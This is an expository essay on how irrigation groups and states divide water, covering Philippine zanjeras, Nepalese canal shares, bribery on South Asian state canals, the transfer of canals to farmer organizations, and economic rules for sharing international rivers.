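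The rules allowed high fines, but farmers usually paid a few pennies at most, depending on the offense and probably on what they could afford. Ostrom argues that a harsh penalty would have caused resentment among farmers who normally kept the rules and broke them once to save a crop. In the Colombian and Kenyan experiments, by contrast, a low fine slightly reduced investment, but inspections were only occasional. In Castellón, about a third of the irrigators dealt with a guard over an offense each year, and everyone could see the guards at work.

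The syndic kept two thirds of each fine and the accuser got the rest. A third of a few pennies was a poor reward for watching, so farmers probably brought cases mainly to protect their own water.

### Shares and split plots in Ilocos Norte

Spanish priests described irrigation societies in Ilocos Norte as early as 1630. These associations, called zanjeras after a Spanish word for ditch, have given people without land a way to get some. A group of tenants would build a canal to a landowner's dry fields. In return, the landowner let them farm part of the newly irrigated land as long as they maintained the works.

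Each founder received one share, called an atar, and the group fixed the number of shares at the start. A share carried one vote and the right to farm an equal portion of the land. Its holder had to supply a day's labor whenever the zanjera called a workday, and a portion of the building materials. SES Library's *Zanjera Danum Irrigation System, Philippines*, part of a collection of case studies at Arizona State University, describes an association with 564 shares.

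In zanjeras founded this way, the members divide their land into at least three sections, running from the head of the canal to the tail, and each member gets a plot in every section. Suppose 30 members farm 30 hectares in three sections. If each had a single one-hectare field, ten of them would lose their whole crop in a drought that left enough water for only two sections. With a third of a hectare in each section, every member would lose a third of his crop, and the total harvest would be the same.

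Split plots also make it easier to decide what to do in a drought. The members can agree to leave the bottom section dry, and nobody bears more than his share of the loss. This fair arrangement also saves water, because none has to travel to the end of the canal. On a Punjab watercourse, by contrast, giving the tail its fair share means losing more water to seepage.

Members with split plots are still tempted to steal water. If one of the 30 members diverts water that would have grown crops worth 30 in the bottom section, his own plot there loses only 1, and the others lose the remaining 29. Split plots mainly affect how members make rules, because no group of them would benefit from a rule that favored the head. They also force farmers to walk between several small fields.

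The members set aside a few plots at the very end of the canal as pay for their officers, which gives them a strong personal interest in getting water to the tail. In the Philippine Daily Inquirer's *The 'zanjeras' of Ilocos Norte*, Carlos Isles, a former consultant to the national irrigation agency, describes an even stronger protection, in which farmers at the end of the canal irrigate first and those nearest the source last. Zanjeras differ in their rules, so some may do this while others leave the bottom section dry in bad years.

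### Nine zanjeras and one dam

Ostrom retells Robert Siy's 1982 findings on a federation of nine zanjeras that share a dam on the Bacarra-Vintar River. The dam is 100 meters long and made of bamboo poles, banana leaves, sand and rock. The river destroys it every rainy season, and in some years three or four times. Several hundred people then spend about a week rebuilding it, working from boats in fast water.

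The federation divides the dam into seven sections, according to the size of each work team and the difficulty of the riverbed. The teams can see each other's progress, and they compete. In 1980 a full share required an average of 53 days of work, meetings and celebrations, ranging from 32 to 86 across the zanjeras. Some farmers held shares jointly, so a working member owed about 39 days. Although the work was unpaid, members missed only a little over two of these days on average. Members paid all their fines for absence in five of the nine zanjeras, and only one zanjera had serious trouble collecting them.

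Siy also compared what the zanjeras contributed with the water they got. The table groups them by size of contribution.

| | Share of labor and materials | Share of water |
|---|---|---|
| Three largest contributors | 48% | 55% |
| Three in the middle | 30% | 25% |
| Three smallest contributors | 22% | 20% |

Each group's share of the water roughly matched its share of the work, though the largest contributors got about 15 percent more water than their work would justify and the middle group about 17 percent less. The annual rebuilding also gives every zanjera a reason to keep the others willing to work, as on the Nepalese canals with temporary headworks.

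Zanjeras near the head can grow two crops a year, while several further down harvest only one. Siy showed that the federation could move some water downstream and raise harvests there without reducing them at the head. He was cautious about recommending this because a zanjera that received more water would probably have to supply more labor and materials, which it might not be able to do. A dispute over the change could also damage the federation. So the link between water and work, which protects members from unpaid labor, can also keep an inefficient division of water in place.

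In a severe dry spell, the federation changes the usual division and gives the downstream zanjeras the whole flow for several nights in a row. Those zanjeras send teams upstream to close the other outlets, and some members stand guard there until morning.

Members of the lower zanjeras were more likely than others to report a shortage during part of the year. Yet when Siy asked about their major irrigation problems, none complained about how the water was divided, and 65 percent of the irrigators he surveyed named the yearly damage to the dam. Many members of the lower zanjeras also belonged to others with better-watered land, which worked much like having split plots. It is less clear whether farmers with land only at the bottom were satisfied.

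### Water that belongs to land, and water for sale

Under proportional rules, somebody still has to decide who holds the shares. *A comparative description of two farmer-managed irrigation systems in Nepal* (Martin and Yoder, 1988) compares two canals in the western hills that allocate shares differently. The villages, Argali and Chherlung, are about two hours' walk apart, grow the same crops and require labor in proportion to water.

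At Argali, whose main canal is more than 300 years old, water for the monsoon rice goes to particular fields in proportion to their area. Farmers can get this water only by inheriting or buying one of these fields. At Chherlung, 27 households paid for most of a canal that opened in 1932, at a cost of 5,000 rupees. They divided this cost into 50 shares, each of which gives its holder one fiftieth of the flow. Shareholders can sell all or part of a share to anyone whose land the canal can reach.

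Both villages divide the flow with a wooden weir called a saacho, which has notches cut to the width of each branch's share. Any farmer can check the shares by eye. Martin and Yoder measured the flow twice a day for 97 days of the 1982 rice season. At Chherlung, a branch near the head received 10.2 percent of the water and was entitled to 9.5 percent. One in the middle received 10.5 percent instead of 11.4, and one at the tail received 20.6 percent instead of 21.8. A tail branch on a smaller canal at Argali got slightly more than its share. These differences between head and tail are far smaller than those on the Punjab and Sindh distributaries.

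The canals differed more in how many people benefited. Farmers in both places had brought in more water by widening and repairing their channels. At Argali the extra water went to the same fields. The farmers no longer had to sleep beside the canal to guard their turn, and some said there was enough water for much more land, but they had nothing to gain by giving it to others. At Chherlung a farmer who needed fewer shares could sell one, which also reduced the labor he owed.

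In 1978, the Chherlung association sold ten new shares for 2,800 rupees each and spent the money on the dam and canal. The irrigated area grew by more than a quarter in one year. By the early 1980s, Chherlung grew monsoon rice on 85 percent of the land its canal could reach, compared with 45 percent at Argali. Chherlung's water supply was about equal to what the crops and soil used, while Argali's was about 1.3 times that.

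Chherlung also admitted more poor people. A fifth of its members were from low castes, and most of their fields first got water after the 1978 sale. At Argali, one low-caste man had managed to buy an irrigated plot with wages he earned in India. In 1985, the water for a piece of land at Chherlung cost only about 2 percent as much as the best irrigated land.

A market helps poor farmers only if they can afford the price. In 1983 the farmers at Argali decided to sell a tenth of their water to raise money for the school. Forty households applied for almost three times the amount on offer, but the price per unit of flow was ten times Chherlung's, and only two could pay. The government then restored the school's budget, and the farmers dropped the sale.

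Martin and Yoder conclude that purchased shares led to better use of the water. This is plausible, but two canals are not enough to prove it. Argali's canal could reach more than twice as much land as Chherlung's, so it would have had to expand much further to serve the same percentage of it. Chherlung's canal was also much younger, and some of its growth came from being new.

Evidence from Spain supports this. Farmers in Alicante have traded water rights separately from land since shortly after the Christian conquest, and they can buy water by the hour at auction. Maass and Anderson estimated that, among the Spanish huertas they studied, Alicante's farmers used inputs other than water most efficiently and Valencia's least efficiently. Their comparison leaves out the cost of the water and of running the canals.

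### Who gains when everyone pays the same

Many irrigation groups divide water in proportion to land but share the work differently. In a survey of irrigation systems in Mexico, Dayton-Johnson found that many combined proportional water with equal costs, so a farmer with three times the land got three times the water and paid no more than anyone else.

Suppose a canal serves a three-hectare farm and a one-hectare farm. The water grows crops worth 100 in total, however the farms divide it, and upkeep costs 40. The last two columns show the value of each farm's crops minus its share of the upkeep.

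| Water | Upkeep | Large farm | Small farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to land | In proportion to land | 45 | 15 |
| In proportion to land | Equal | 55 | 5 |
| Equal | Equal | 30 | 30 |
| Equal | In proportion to land | 20 | 40 |

The total is always 60, so the farmers choose only how to divide it. When both water and upkeep are in proportion to land, each hectare earns 15. The large farmer gains 10 from the Mexican combination, all of it at the small farmer's expense. The small farmer does best when water is divided equally and upkeep is in proportion to land, though a real one-hectare farm might be unable to use half the water.

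The Mexican combination can also break down. If upkeep rose to 60, the small farmer would have to pay 30 for water that earns him 25, so he would do better to quit. If the large farmer could not use the freed water, he would be left with 15, compared with 30 under proportional costs. Small farms on the three surveyed Nepalese canals carried a similar burden.

Equal contributions do have advantages. Counting one worker per household is easier than tracking who owns what, and a group that has to save its canal overnight needs as many people as it can get. Argali and Chherlung both switch to one worker per household in an emergency. At Argali, a household with a quarter of a hectare of rice land normally sends a worker every second day, so the emergency rule doubles its burden, while a household with a whole hectare sends one worker instead of two.

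Smallholders at Argali protested this at the annual meeting in 1983. After a long discussion, the members kept the rule but agreed to declare an emergency only when there really was one. This mattered because emergency repairs took up about a third of all maintenance labor in an average year, although the records do not show how much of that labor came under the equal rule.

### Fair to whom?

Proportional rules treat members consistently but do not redistribute land. If one family owns ten times as much land as another, it gets ten times the water, and larger harvests may help it buy more land. People outside the group get no share. At Argali, farmers who grew rice with water that drained from members' fields could not join, because they had not invested in the canal and the members feared that any new right would leave less for them in a drought.

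The same inequality can affect rule-making. A zanjera gives one vote per share, and members originally had one share each. In Alicante a farmer needs 1.8 hectares to vote in the general assembly, and 63 percent of farms are smaller than one hectare, so most farmers have no vote. The zanjeras began more equal than most irrigation groups, but they admitted only the founders. As families grew, three brothers might inherit one share and have to divide its land and duties.

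A more basic objection is that Ostrom picked the huertas and zanjeras because they had lasted, and canals that collapsed may have had proportional rules too. Ostrom's book also examines shared resources that people failed to manage, including irrigation projects in Sri Lanka, but these differ from Valencia in much more than how they divide water.

Farmers in the long-lived cases also had other advantages. They did not differ greatly in wealth, skill or ethnicity, and they expected their children to inherit the same fields. Irrigators in eastern Spain had unusual freedom from the king in making their rules. Alicante was an exception, since the crown owned its main dam from 1739 to 1840, and the farmers waited another 25 years for the right to choose the canal's officers.

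### How the systems fare now

Valencia's Water Court still meets, and in 2009 UNESCO added it and its counterpart in Murcia to its list of intangible cultural heritage. A dam completed upstream in 1951 evens out the river's flow, so farmers now seldom need the drought rules. The court's survival since then is therefore weaker evidence that the rules can handle scarcity than its survival before the dam.

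Nobody seems to have an exact count of the zanjeras. Siy reported 686 communal irrigation systems in Ilocos Norte in 1979, Lewis's *Ilocano Irrigation* (1991) mentions more than a thousand, and Isles estimates 2,000. The differences probably reflect what each writer counted rather than growth.

Many zanjeras are active, and some have expanded beyond irrigation. The zanjera irrigators of Bacarra run one of the province's largest cooperatives, which received a government grant of 5 million pesos for a trading center, according to SEARCA's *Ilocos coop gets P5-M grant to boost marketing of agri products*. The Philippine Department of Agriculture's *Ilocos Norte* lists grants to two zanjera associations in 2025 for raising goats and cattle. The Philippine Information Agency's *DAR facilitates agreement with Ilocos Norte farmers organizations* (2021) lists a zanjera of pump irrigators among the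 groups that received government help in 2021. Its members may depend less on a shared dam. Isles quotes a zanjera leader who was proud not to beg the government for help but said they would not reject it.

These grants show that the associations still exist and can organize their members, but not whether water reaches the last plots or how many days people now spend working on the dams. A new count of labor and water in the Bacarra-Vintar federation, compared with Siy's from 1980, would be much better evidence.

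SES Library's *Argali Raj Kulo (Jethi Kulo) Irrigation System, Argali Village Panchayat, Southern Nepal*, updated in 2025, describes a canal that still works but has fewer young people to maintain it and more silt from deforested slopes upstream. Low-caste households without irrigated land remain excluded from the monsoon rice. The entry relies mainly on fieldwork from the 1980s, so it is not strong evidence of the canal's present condition. It also calls the canal's leader hereditary, although Martin and Yoder found that the members elected him.

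## State-run canals: bribes, theft and shortfalls at the tail

The irrigators of Valencia and Ilocos Norte choose the people who guard their water and can replace them. On most of the large canals of South Asia, a government department employs the guards and controls the gates and the repair budget. In *Trust as a Factor in Canal Performance*, the political economist Robert Wade describes the usual design of Indian canals outside the northwest. One source feeds 50,000 to 100,000 hectares or more, and the water can take a week to travel from head to tail. Officials run the canal down to the outlet, and farmers take over below it.

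### How a department changes the bargain

When the state pays for a canal's upkeep, head-enders lose nothing if tail-enders refuse to work, as on the Indus distributaries. Tail-enders can't put pressure on officials by withholding money either. In India, officials drew the same salary even if the tail of their canal ran dry. In most states a separate department collected the water fees, and even where irrigation staff collected them, their department's budget did not depend on the amount.

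Head-enders who want extra water therefore have to reach an agreement with an official, and tail-enders have to go to the same official for their share. The canal's design leaves that official a lot to decide. Water flows more or less continuously past gated outlets, with few structures across the main canal to hold its level steady. Staff have to keep adjusting the gates as the level changes, and moving one gate changes the level upstream, where other gates then need adjusting. They seldom keep up, and farmers reset the gates to suit themselves, which makes the flow less predictable for everyone else.

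Wade takes the phrase "syndrome of anarchy" from Henry Hart, who wrote about Indian canals in 1978. Farmers don't believe they will get water on time if they stop stealing it, and officials don't believe farmers will stop stealing if the water comes on time. Each side then behaves in a way that confirms the other's suspicion. Wade doubts that harsher penalties would help, because a state can enforce a rule through punishment only when few people want to break it. He thinks many farmers would hold back if they were confident that others would too, since a farmer who steals may set off other thefts that leave him worse off. That argument is weakest for the first farm on the canal, because the thefts its owner sets off happen mostly downstream.

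### The market in irrigation posts

Wade did field work in Andhra Pradesh between 1975 and 1982, and in 1982 he published an account of corruption among South Indian irrigation officials. Some engineers raised large illicit sums by taking kickbacks from contractors on construction and repairs, and payments from farmers for water. They kept some of the money and passed the rest to superior officers and politicians.

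Politicians could demand a share because they controlled transfers. They could sell an engineer a lucrative post and move him out of it if he paid too little or refused favors to contractors who supported the politicians. They constantly needed cash for elections. People in the area said a man needed at least 100,000 rupees to consider running for the state legislature. In the 1981 local elections, a serious candidate for village head could expect to spend 30,000 to 50,000 rupees if he had an opponent. Some ministers may also have had to pay the chief minister for their jobs.

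Wade offers this as a model that becomes plausible once spelled out. There are no public accounts of bribes to check it against, but evidence from elsewhere in India fits parts of it. NIPFP's *Black Income From Public Expenditure* quotes a government inquiry of 1964, whose witnesses said officials usually took 7 to 11 percent of the value of public works contracts. Executive engineers and the ranks below them shared the money. In 1979 Pant reported much larger cuts on the Kosi canals in Bihar. Of every 100 rupees the department paid a contractor, about 30 went to supervisors and higher officers and 10 to office staff. The contractor kept 10 to 20 as profit, which left 40 to 50 for the work. A canal that gets half the desilting recorded on its books will carry less water to the tail, so tail-enders lose from corrupt contracts even if nobody sells their water.

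Frequent transfers make matters worse. Wade found that officers typically stayed in one post for 15 to 20 months or less. If an engineer paid 90,000 rupees for a post (an invented figure) and kept it for 18 months, he would have to collect 5,000 a month to break even. If he expected to lose it after 12 months, he would have to collect 7,500. He would also have little reason to care about the state of the canal in three years, so he would be more like Olson's roving bandit than the stationary one.

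Bribery on these canals has not ended. In June 2026, anti-corruption officers in Telangana, which was part of Andhra Pradesh when Wade did his field work, caught an irrigation engineer taking a bribe of 200,000 rupees in his office after a farmer reported him, according to Telangana Today's *Irrigation AEE caught by ACB for accepting Rs 2 lakh as bribe* (2026). One arrest is little evidence of how common such bribes are, or of whether engineers still pay for their posts.

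### Why a shortage is good for business

A farmer pays for water because he is afraid of losing his crop. If the crop is worth $H$, and he thinks the chance of losing it is $p_0$ if he doesn't pay and $p_1$ if he does, the most he should be willing to pay is

$$b = (p_0 - p_1)H$$

If a farmer has a 5 percent risk of losing a crop worth 1,000, he would pay a bribe of up to 50 to remove that risk. If he comes to fear a 40 percent risk, he would pay up to 400, even if the reservoir holds as much water as before. A poor family that could not survive a lost harvest might pay more than these amounts.

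Wade writes that officials had an incentive to reduce farmers' confidence in the water supply, because this raised the protection money they could extract. They could cut off a vulnerable area, threaten to do so, or spread a rumor of shortage. When an engineer warned that water would be short in the second season, farmers were liable to take this as a signal to bring money. An honest engineer who gave the same warning in a real drought would have had trouble persuading them to plant a crop that needs less water.

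But an official who takes bribes and never delivers will soon stop getting them, so he needs some reputation for keeping his side of the deal. In the formula, $p_1$ has to stay low while $p_0$ rises.

### Can bribes get water to the tail?

Extra water is often worth little to a head-ender and a great deal to a tail-ender, so bribery might work like a market in which tail-enders outbid head-enders. Wade thought this possible, and identified villages and distributaries at the tail that would almost certainly have gone dry in a shortage if the staff had not worked much harder than usual, in return for payment, to bring the water down. Where the villages upstream lost no yield, the result was fairer and more productive.

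He had the strong impression that this did not happen often enough to make up for the uncertainty that officials had an interest in creating. They could make plenty of money from contracts or threats without patrolling the canal. Tail-enders' bribes also take more work to earn. A head-ender pays an official to ignore one open gate, but a tail-ender pays him to keep dozens of gates closed for days, against the wishes of everyone who wants them open.

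Wade was also cautious about abolishing the payments. The official plan for which land should grow which crops often made no ecological sense, so strict enforcement would have caused problems of its own. Irrigation took more than half of some states' development budgets, and it may have kept its political support partly because politicians and officials could profit from it in the short term.

### Organized villages near the tail

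Wade's 1988 book, *Village Republics*, found that some villages in the same region had built strong institutions. They had a council and a common fund, and they hired men to share out the canal water among the fields. These villages tended to be near the tails of the distributaries. Most villages upstream had no such institutions, though they were under the same laws and the same department.

Scarcity explains much of the difference. Where water is plentiful, a farmer can irrigate by opening his ditch, so a hired irrigator would save him little. Further down the canal, farmers may lose a crop unless somebody follows the water up the channel, keeps it coming and stops neighbors from fighting over it. Working together also takes much less labor there. If 100 farmers each spent 10 nights guarding their own supply, they would use 1,000 nights of labor, whereas 10 hired men could patrol for a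 month with 300.

A common fund can also pay an official on behalf of the whole village, when a single tail-ender may not be able to afford it. But scarcity helps villages organize only up to a point, because a village where the canal never brings any water has nothing to share. Fujita and colleagues found that Philippine farmers had trouble organizing where water was abundant everywhere, which fits the same account.

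The villages' success did not make the whole canal fairer. Wade notes that even where villages can organize the distribution of their own water, the syndrome of anarchy may continue between villages, with each trying to take more than its share. A village that shares water carefully among its own fields can still take water due to the next village downstream.

### Patrollers in India and South Korea

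Wade's *How to Make 'Street Level' Bureaucracies Work Better* (1992) compares the patrollers who opened and closed canal gates in Andhra Pradesh with their counterparts in South Korea. Both groups worked out of their managers' sight and dealt every day with farmers who wanted more than their share of water, but the rules for employing them were almost opposite.

| | Andhra Pradesh | South Korea |
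|---|---|---|
| Other work | Full-time, so he can farm very little land | Must also farm in the area he patrols |
| Who chooses him | The local engineer | The headmen of the villages he serves |
| Length of job | Permanent after probation | One year, unless the headmen renominate him |
| Home | Must not work in the area of his native village | Must live in the area he patrols |
| Transfers | Moves at least every six years | Stays in one place |

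The Indian rules aim to stop a patroller from favoring his relatives, but they also mean he loses nothing when the crops fail. The Korean patroller's own rice depends on the same canal, and the headmen can drop him after a bad year. Each member of the Korean office staff also had to make unannounced visits to one patroller once or twice a week, and usually talked to farmers on the way. The office could therefore learn of a dry field in many ways, whereas in India the news passed up a chain of officials, each of whom could hold it back.

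Farmers' fees paid most of the running costs of Korea's canal associations, about 80 percent in the one Wade studied in detail, so the staff as a whole depended on harvests. The farmers did not control the associations, and the government appointed the top officials of those that ran the bigger canals. Wade thinks frequent inspections from the capital kept local staff from growing complacent and colluding in corruption.

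Wade's comparison cannot show how much the rules themselves achieved, because South Korea also had smaller canals, an authoritarian government and more water relative to land. Even so, he says its canals were not run very proficiently, and he recommends only that India experiment with similar contracts. A Korean patroller covered 100 to 150 hectares, so the headmen's votes protected the lower end of his beat, which isn't the same as protecting the tail of a canal that serves 100,000 hectares.

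### Influence on the Punjab canals

In Pakistan's Punjab, the outlets have no gates, so officials have less to decide from day to day. But farmers can pay them for permission to enlarge their outlets and take more water. An altered outlet is easier to study than a gate that was open for one night, because researchers can measure it and compare it with the official design.

*Corruption and allocation of water* (Rinaudo, 2002) combines water measurements with social and economic data on farmers at 420 outlets in southern Punjab to examine who takes part in illegal exchanges. It concludes that corruption can determine how water from a large public canal is divided. *Encroached entitlements* describes the struggle over water in this region as a political contest in which farmers can spend money on lobbying to make their legal share more secure or to lower the expected cost of taking somebody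 else's.

The second kind of lobbying is worth most to those who are well placed to steal. In an invented example, an illegal outlet brings in 50 a year and its owner has a 30 percent chance of paying a fine of 200, so he expects to lose 10. If a friend in the legislature cuts that chance to 10 percent, the owner expects to gain 30 and would pay up to that much each year for the friendship. A tail-ender who lobbies to get the outlet closed can at best recover water he was already entitled to.

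The economists Jacoby and Mansuri tested whether influence has this effect across the whole Indus system. *Misgoverning the Commons* (2017) used land ownership records to build an index of farmers' lobbying power, and *Enforcement for sale* (2020) used such records for nearly a quarter of a million irrigators. Water and land values both fell from head to tail, and fell more steeply on channels where head-enders had more lobbying power.

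The land values reflect the water that buyers expect over many years, so a temporary blockage at the head would hardly lower the price of a field at the tail, but thefts that everyone expects to continue would. Influential families may still have bought land at the head of canals whose tails were already the driest, for example because of bad soil. In that case, their influence would be partly a result of the steep decline rather than its cause.

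### When farmer organizations took over

If officials sell water, handing the canals to farmers seems the obvious remedy. In Nepal, farmer-managed systems got adequate water to the tail 53 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for government systems. Pakistan's government transferred the management of some Indus system channels in Punjab to local farmer organizations, while the irrigation bureaucracy kept the rest.

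Brookings' *The elusive promise of local governance*, written by one of the researchers who studied the reform, explains that such evidence is rare because governments seldom decentralize in a way that permits a careful comparison, and because objective data on corruption are hard to find. A partial reform makes comparison easier. Flow measurements provide some objective data, since water that enters a channel but never reaches its lower end has either seeped away or gone to somebody upstream.

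*Decentralizing corruption* (Jacoby, Mansuri and Fatima, 2021) compared the two groups of channels using measurements of canal flow from across the province between 2006 and 2014. In rough terms, and with invented numbers, if the water reaching the tail fell from 80 to 70 percent of the proper amount on the transferred channels, and from 80 to 78 percent on the others, the reform would be to blame for 8 of the 10 points lost on the transferred channels. The comparison largely removes the effect of seepage, which changes little when a different body takes charge.

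They found that theft rose on the transferred channels compared with those that officials still ran. Agricultural surplus fell, and wealth moved from some farmers to others. Theft can reduce the total as well as redistribute it, because a stolen unit of water usually adds less to a well-watered field than it takes from a dry one. *Decentralization and redistribution*, an earlier version of the study by Jacoby, Mansuri and Fatima, reports that theft rose more on channels with larger landowners upstream.

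This is the best evidence available on transfer, and it counts against transfer as a general solution. Its main weakness is the assumption that, without the reform, theft would have changed by the same amount in both groups of channels. If the government had chosen areas where powerful farmers were already taking over, the comparison would wrongly attribute an existing trend to the reform, and the link to large landowners would still appear.

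The Nepalese and Pakistani results are compatible. Most of Nepal's farmer-managed systems had temporary headworks, so head-enders needed the tail-enders before anyone wrote a rule. In Punjab, by contrast, farmer organizations took over channels that the state had built, along with whatever inequality of land and influence already existed there. The transfer removed officials who might have sold the tail-enders' water but might sometimes have protected it, and it gave head-enders no new reason to need the tail-enders.

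### Organizers at Gal Oya

In Sri Lanka, the Gal Oya project put much more effort into preparing farmers to cooperate. *Gal Oya Farmer Organization Programme* (Perera, 1985) describes it as a joint project of the Sri Lankan government and the United States Agency for International Development, which began in late 1979 and was run by the Irrigation Department. Engineers repaired the run-down system while organizers lived among the farmers and helped them form groups. The groups usually started with small tasks on their own channel, such as clearing silt or taking turns with the water, and later sent representatives to deal with officials. In many groups, head-enders agreed to pass water on.

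The organizers brought together neighbors who could see how dry the last fields were, without giving the tail-enders any new leverage. They also gave farmers at the head some assurance that the water they left would reach those fields and not the next farmer's. Talking had a similar effect in the experiments with Colombian and Kenyan villagers.

Researchers disagree about whether the gains lasted. Uphoff and Wijayaratna, in *Demonstrated Benefits from Social Capital* (2000), report that the farmers' organizations were still productive. In the dry season of 1997, engineers thought there was too little water for a rice crop, but the farmers shared what there was and harvested one. Razak, in *The rise and fall of the farmer organization program in Gal Oya* (1996), had already treated the program as over. Both may be right, since the habit of sharing can survive on some channels after a program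 loses its organizers and budget. Uphoff had helped set up the program, so independent confirmation would be useful.

The repairs also make it harder to judge the organizers' effect, because a rebuilt canal delivers more water and head-enders find it easier to be generous when they have enough. Nobody can say how much the repairs and the organizers each contributed without comparing similar canals that got only one of them.

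### Leaving officials less to sell

Replacing the people in charge may matter less than reducing what they can sell. In *Institutionalised corruption in Indonesian irrigation*, Suhardiman and Mollinga (2016) found that a system of payments inside the irrigation agency, set up under Suharto, continued after his fall. The rules of bribery had become part of how the agency worked.

Wade's proposals are meant to make farmers less dependent on an official's daily decisions. One is a reservoir partway down the canal, where the department's responsibility ends. Farmers can see how much water is in it and know that it is theirs, so rumors of shortage worry them less. These reservoirs take up farmland, silt up and lose a lot of water, and Japanese engineers left them out of most canals in Taiwan, partly because of the cost. In Gujarat, the department sold water in bulk to all the farmers on a small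 channel, who then divided it and collected the fee themselves. This needs no reservoir, but the channel served only about 400 acres of sugarcane, a valuable, low-risk crop. Automatic gates like those used in France and Morocco hold the flow steady without an operator. They cost about twice as much as ordinary gates, and Wade had heard that the difference might add 5 to 10 percent to the cost of a canal.

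Measuring the flow can also expose theft, and sensors have made this cheaper, but it matters who takes the readings. In Andhra Pradesh, the patroller who might sell the water also read the gauges and recorded where it went. The near-real-time gauges that Wescoat and colleagues describe could send readings straight to a public website, and the patroller would then no longer control the record.

Satellites can cover more land for less money, but they mainly show how well crops are growing. Sathiyamoorthy and colleagues could use them to study how well whole irrigation tanks performed. On an Indus canal, though, the fields at the tail may look green because their owners are pumping salty groundwater, so the theft would not be visible in the image.

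Better measurements alone are also not enough, because the owner of an oversized outlet may be able to bribe whoever is supposed to act on them. Canal flows were recorded across Punjab throughout the years Jacoby and colleagues studied, and theft still rose on the transferred channels.

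## Upstream and downstream states: bargaining over shared rivers

When a landowner in Punjab bribes an official for a bigger outlet, a government could still overrule them both. Nobody has that power over two states on the same river. A downstream state can complain to an international court, but the court can usually hear the case only if both states have consented, and it has no police to enforce its judgment.

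Most downstream states also lack the leverage that labor gives tail-enders in Nepal. The upstream state gets its water without a shared dam that must be rebuilt each spring, so the downstream state has no labor to withhold. The upstream state can therefore do well without an agreement, and each new upstream dam can strengthen its position. The downstream state may also have few allies. *Collusion in the polluted river problem* (Álvarez-Mozos, van den Brink and Jané-Ballarín, 2026) cites the economist Scott Barrett's count of at least 200 rivers that cross a border, 148 of which run through only two countries.

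But states have things to trade or threaten with that farmers don't, such as money, electricity, ports and armies.

### Three claims to the same water

Upstream states have often claimed absolute sovereignty, the right to do as they like with water on their own territory. Lawyers also call this the Harmon doctrine, after Judson Harmon, the United States attorney general who advised in 1895 that his country owed Mexico nothing for water that American farmers took from the Rio Grande. The United States nevertheless agreed in 1906 to deliver 60,000 acre-feet a year to Mexico, while denying that Mexico had any legal claim to it.

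Downstream states have claimed the opposite, a right to an undiminished flow. Lawyers call this doctrine unlimited territorial integrity, and it forbids any state to change the river in a way that harms a state below it. On a dry river these claims can't all be met, because the last state claims all the water from upstream and the state just above it claims nearly as much.

The third claim, equitable use, is that each state on a river is entitled to a reasonable share. The United Nations adopted this principle in its 1997 Watercourses Convention, which lists factors for judging what is reasonable, including climate, population, existing uses and available alternatives. The convention also requires states to take all appropriate measures to avoid causing significant harm, and to notify their neighbors of plans that could affect them. Upstream states tend to stress equitable use, while downstream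 states tend to stress the duty not to harm.

China and Turkey, which are upstream on several major rivers, voted against the 1997 UN Watercourses Convention, as did Burundi. It came into force only in 2014. If talks fail, one party can demand a fact-finding commission, but the others only have to consider its report in good faith. The convention therefore gives states common terms for discussing their disputes but does not settle how much water each one gets.

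### Paying a state to leave water in the river

*Sharing a River* (Ambec and Sprumont, 2002) turned the first two doctrines into limits on what each state should gain from an agreement. In its model, states lie one after another along a river that gains water in each one. Each state can use the water that reaches it or let it flow on, but can't send it back upstream. Each extra unit of water is worth less to a state than the one before, and states can pay each other money.

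In an example from Ambec and Dinar (2010), in *Hot Stuff*, three states have the same needs, and $x$ units of water are worth $100x - x^2/2$ to each of them. The river picks up 80 units in the first state, 60 in the second and 40 in the third. The 80th unit is worth only about 20 to the first state, while another unit would be worth about 60 to the third. Their total value is highest if each state uses 60 units, so the first state has to release 20 units and the second has to let them pass to the third.

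| State | Water it picks up | Value of using all of it | Value of using 60 units | Payment | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (source) | 80 | 4,800 | 4,200 | +600 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 60 | 4,200 | 4,200 | +100 | 4,300 |
| 3 (mouth) | 40 | 3,200 | 4,200 | −700 | 3,500 |
| Total | 180 | 12,200 | 12,600 | 0 | 12,600 |

The payments follow Ambec and Sprumont's rule, under which each state gets what it adds by joining the states upstream of it. The first state can get 4,800 alone. The first two, sharing 140 units equally, can get 9,100, so the second state adds 4,300. All three can get 12,600, so the third adds 3,500. If $v(1,\dots,i)$ is the most that the first $i$ states can get together, then state $i$ receives

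$$z_i = v(1,\dots,i) - v(1,\dots,i-1)$$

Ambec and Sprumont derive this rule from two requirements. The first, based on absolute sovereignty, sets a minimum: no group of states should get less than it could by leaving the agreement and using its own water. The second, based on the right to an undiminished flow, sets a maximum: no group should get more than it could if the other states did not exist. For the first state, both limits are 4,800, since no state upstream affects its supply. For the first two states together, both are 9,100. The minimum and maximum are equal for every group that starts at the source, so only one division is possible.

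This compromise is odd because the source state gains nothing, as its payment of 600 exactly covers the value of the water it gives up. Of the 400 that cooperation adds, the second state gets 100 and the third gets 300. An equal split would give each state about 133, and in this example no group could do better by leaving. It would break only the fairness limit, because the source state would get more than it could with the river to itself. A government at the source might not see that as unfair.

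Other economists have since proposed different divisions, some borrowed from the rules for dividing a bankrupt firm's assets. *Sharing a River among Satiable Countries* (Ambec and Ehlers, 2006) keeps the original rule but allows for states that can have too much water, for example because of floods. This creates a new difficulty, because a state in the middle may do better by staying out and letting the others pay. If the first and third states make a deal without the second, the second can take what it wants from the water on its way down. With more than three states, there may be no division that keeps everyone in if those who leave can expect the rest to go on cooperating.

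### Promises made in an average year

An agreement that leaves the source state with no gain is also fragile. Suppose the state's supply falls from 80 units to 70, but it still owes 20 units in return for a payment of 600. Those 20 units are now worth 800 to it, so it does better to keep them and lose the payment. In this example, any shortfall at the source would give the state reason to break the agreement.

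Ambec and Dinar compare this with a rule that favors the upstream states as much as they can justify. No group of states may do better by leaving the agreement, and no state may end up better off than if it had all the water it could use. In the example, this rule gives the first state 800 and the second 200, and the third pays 1,000. The first state then just breaks even by keeping its promise when its supply falls to 70 units. At 60 units, delivering the promised water would cost it 1,000, so it would break the agreement under either rule.

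A treaty could instead guarantee the downstream state a share of the flow. If the first state owed a quarter of its water, it would owe 15 units in the year when it had only 60, at a cost of about 713. Ambec and Dinar cite a study by Ansink and Ruijs that finds proportional agreements more stable than fixed ones. But under a proportional agreement the downstream state gets less water in a drought, which it may have signed the treaty to avoid.

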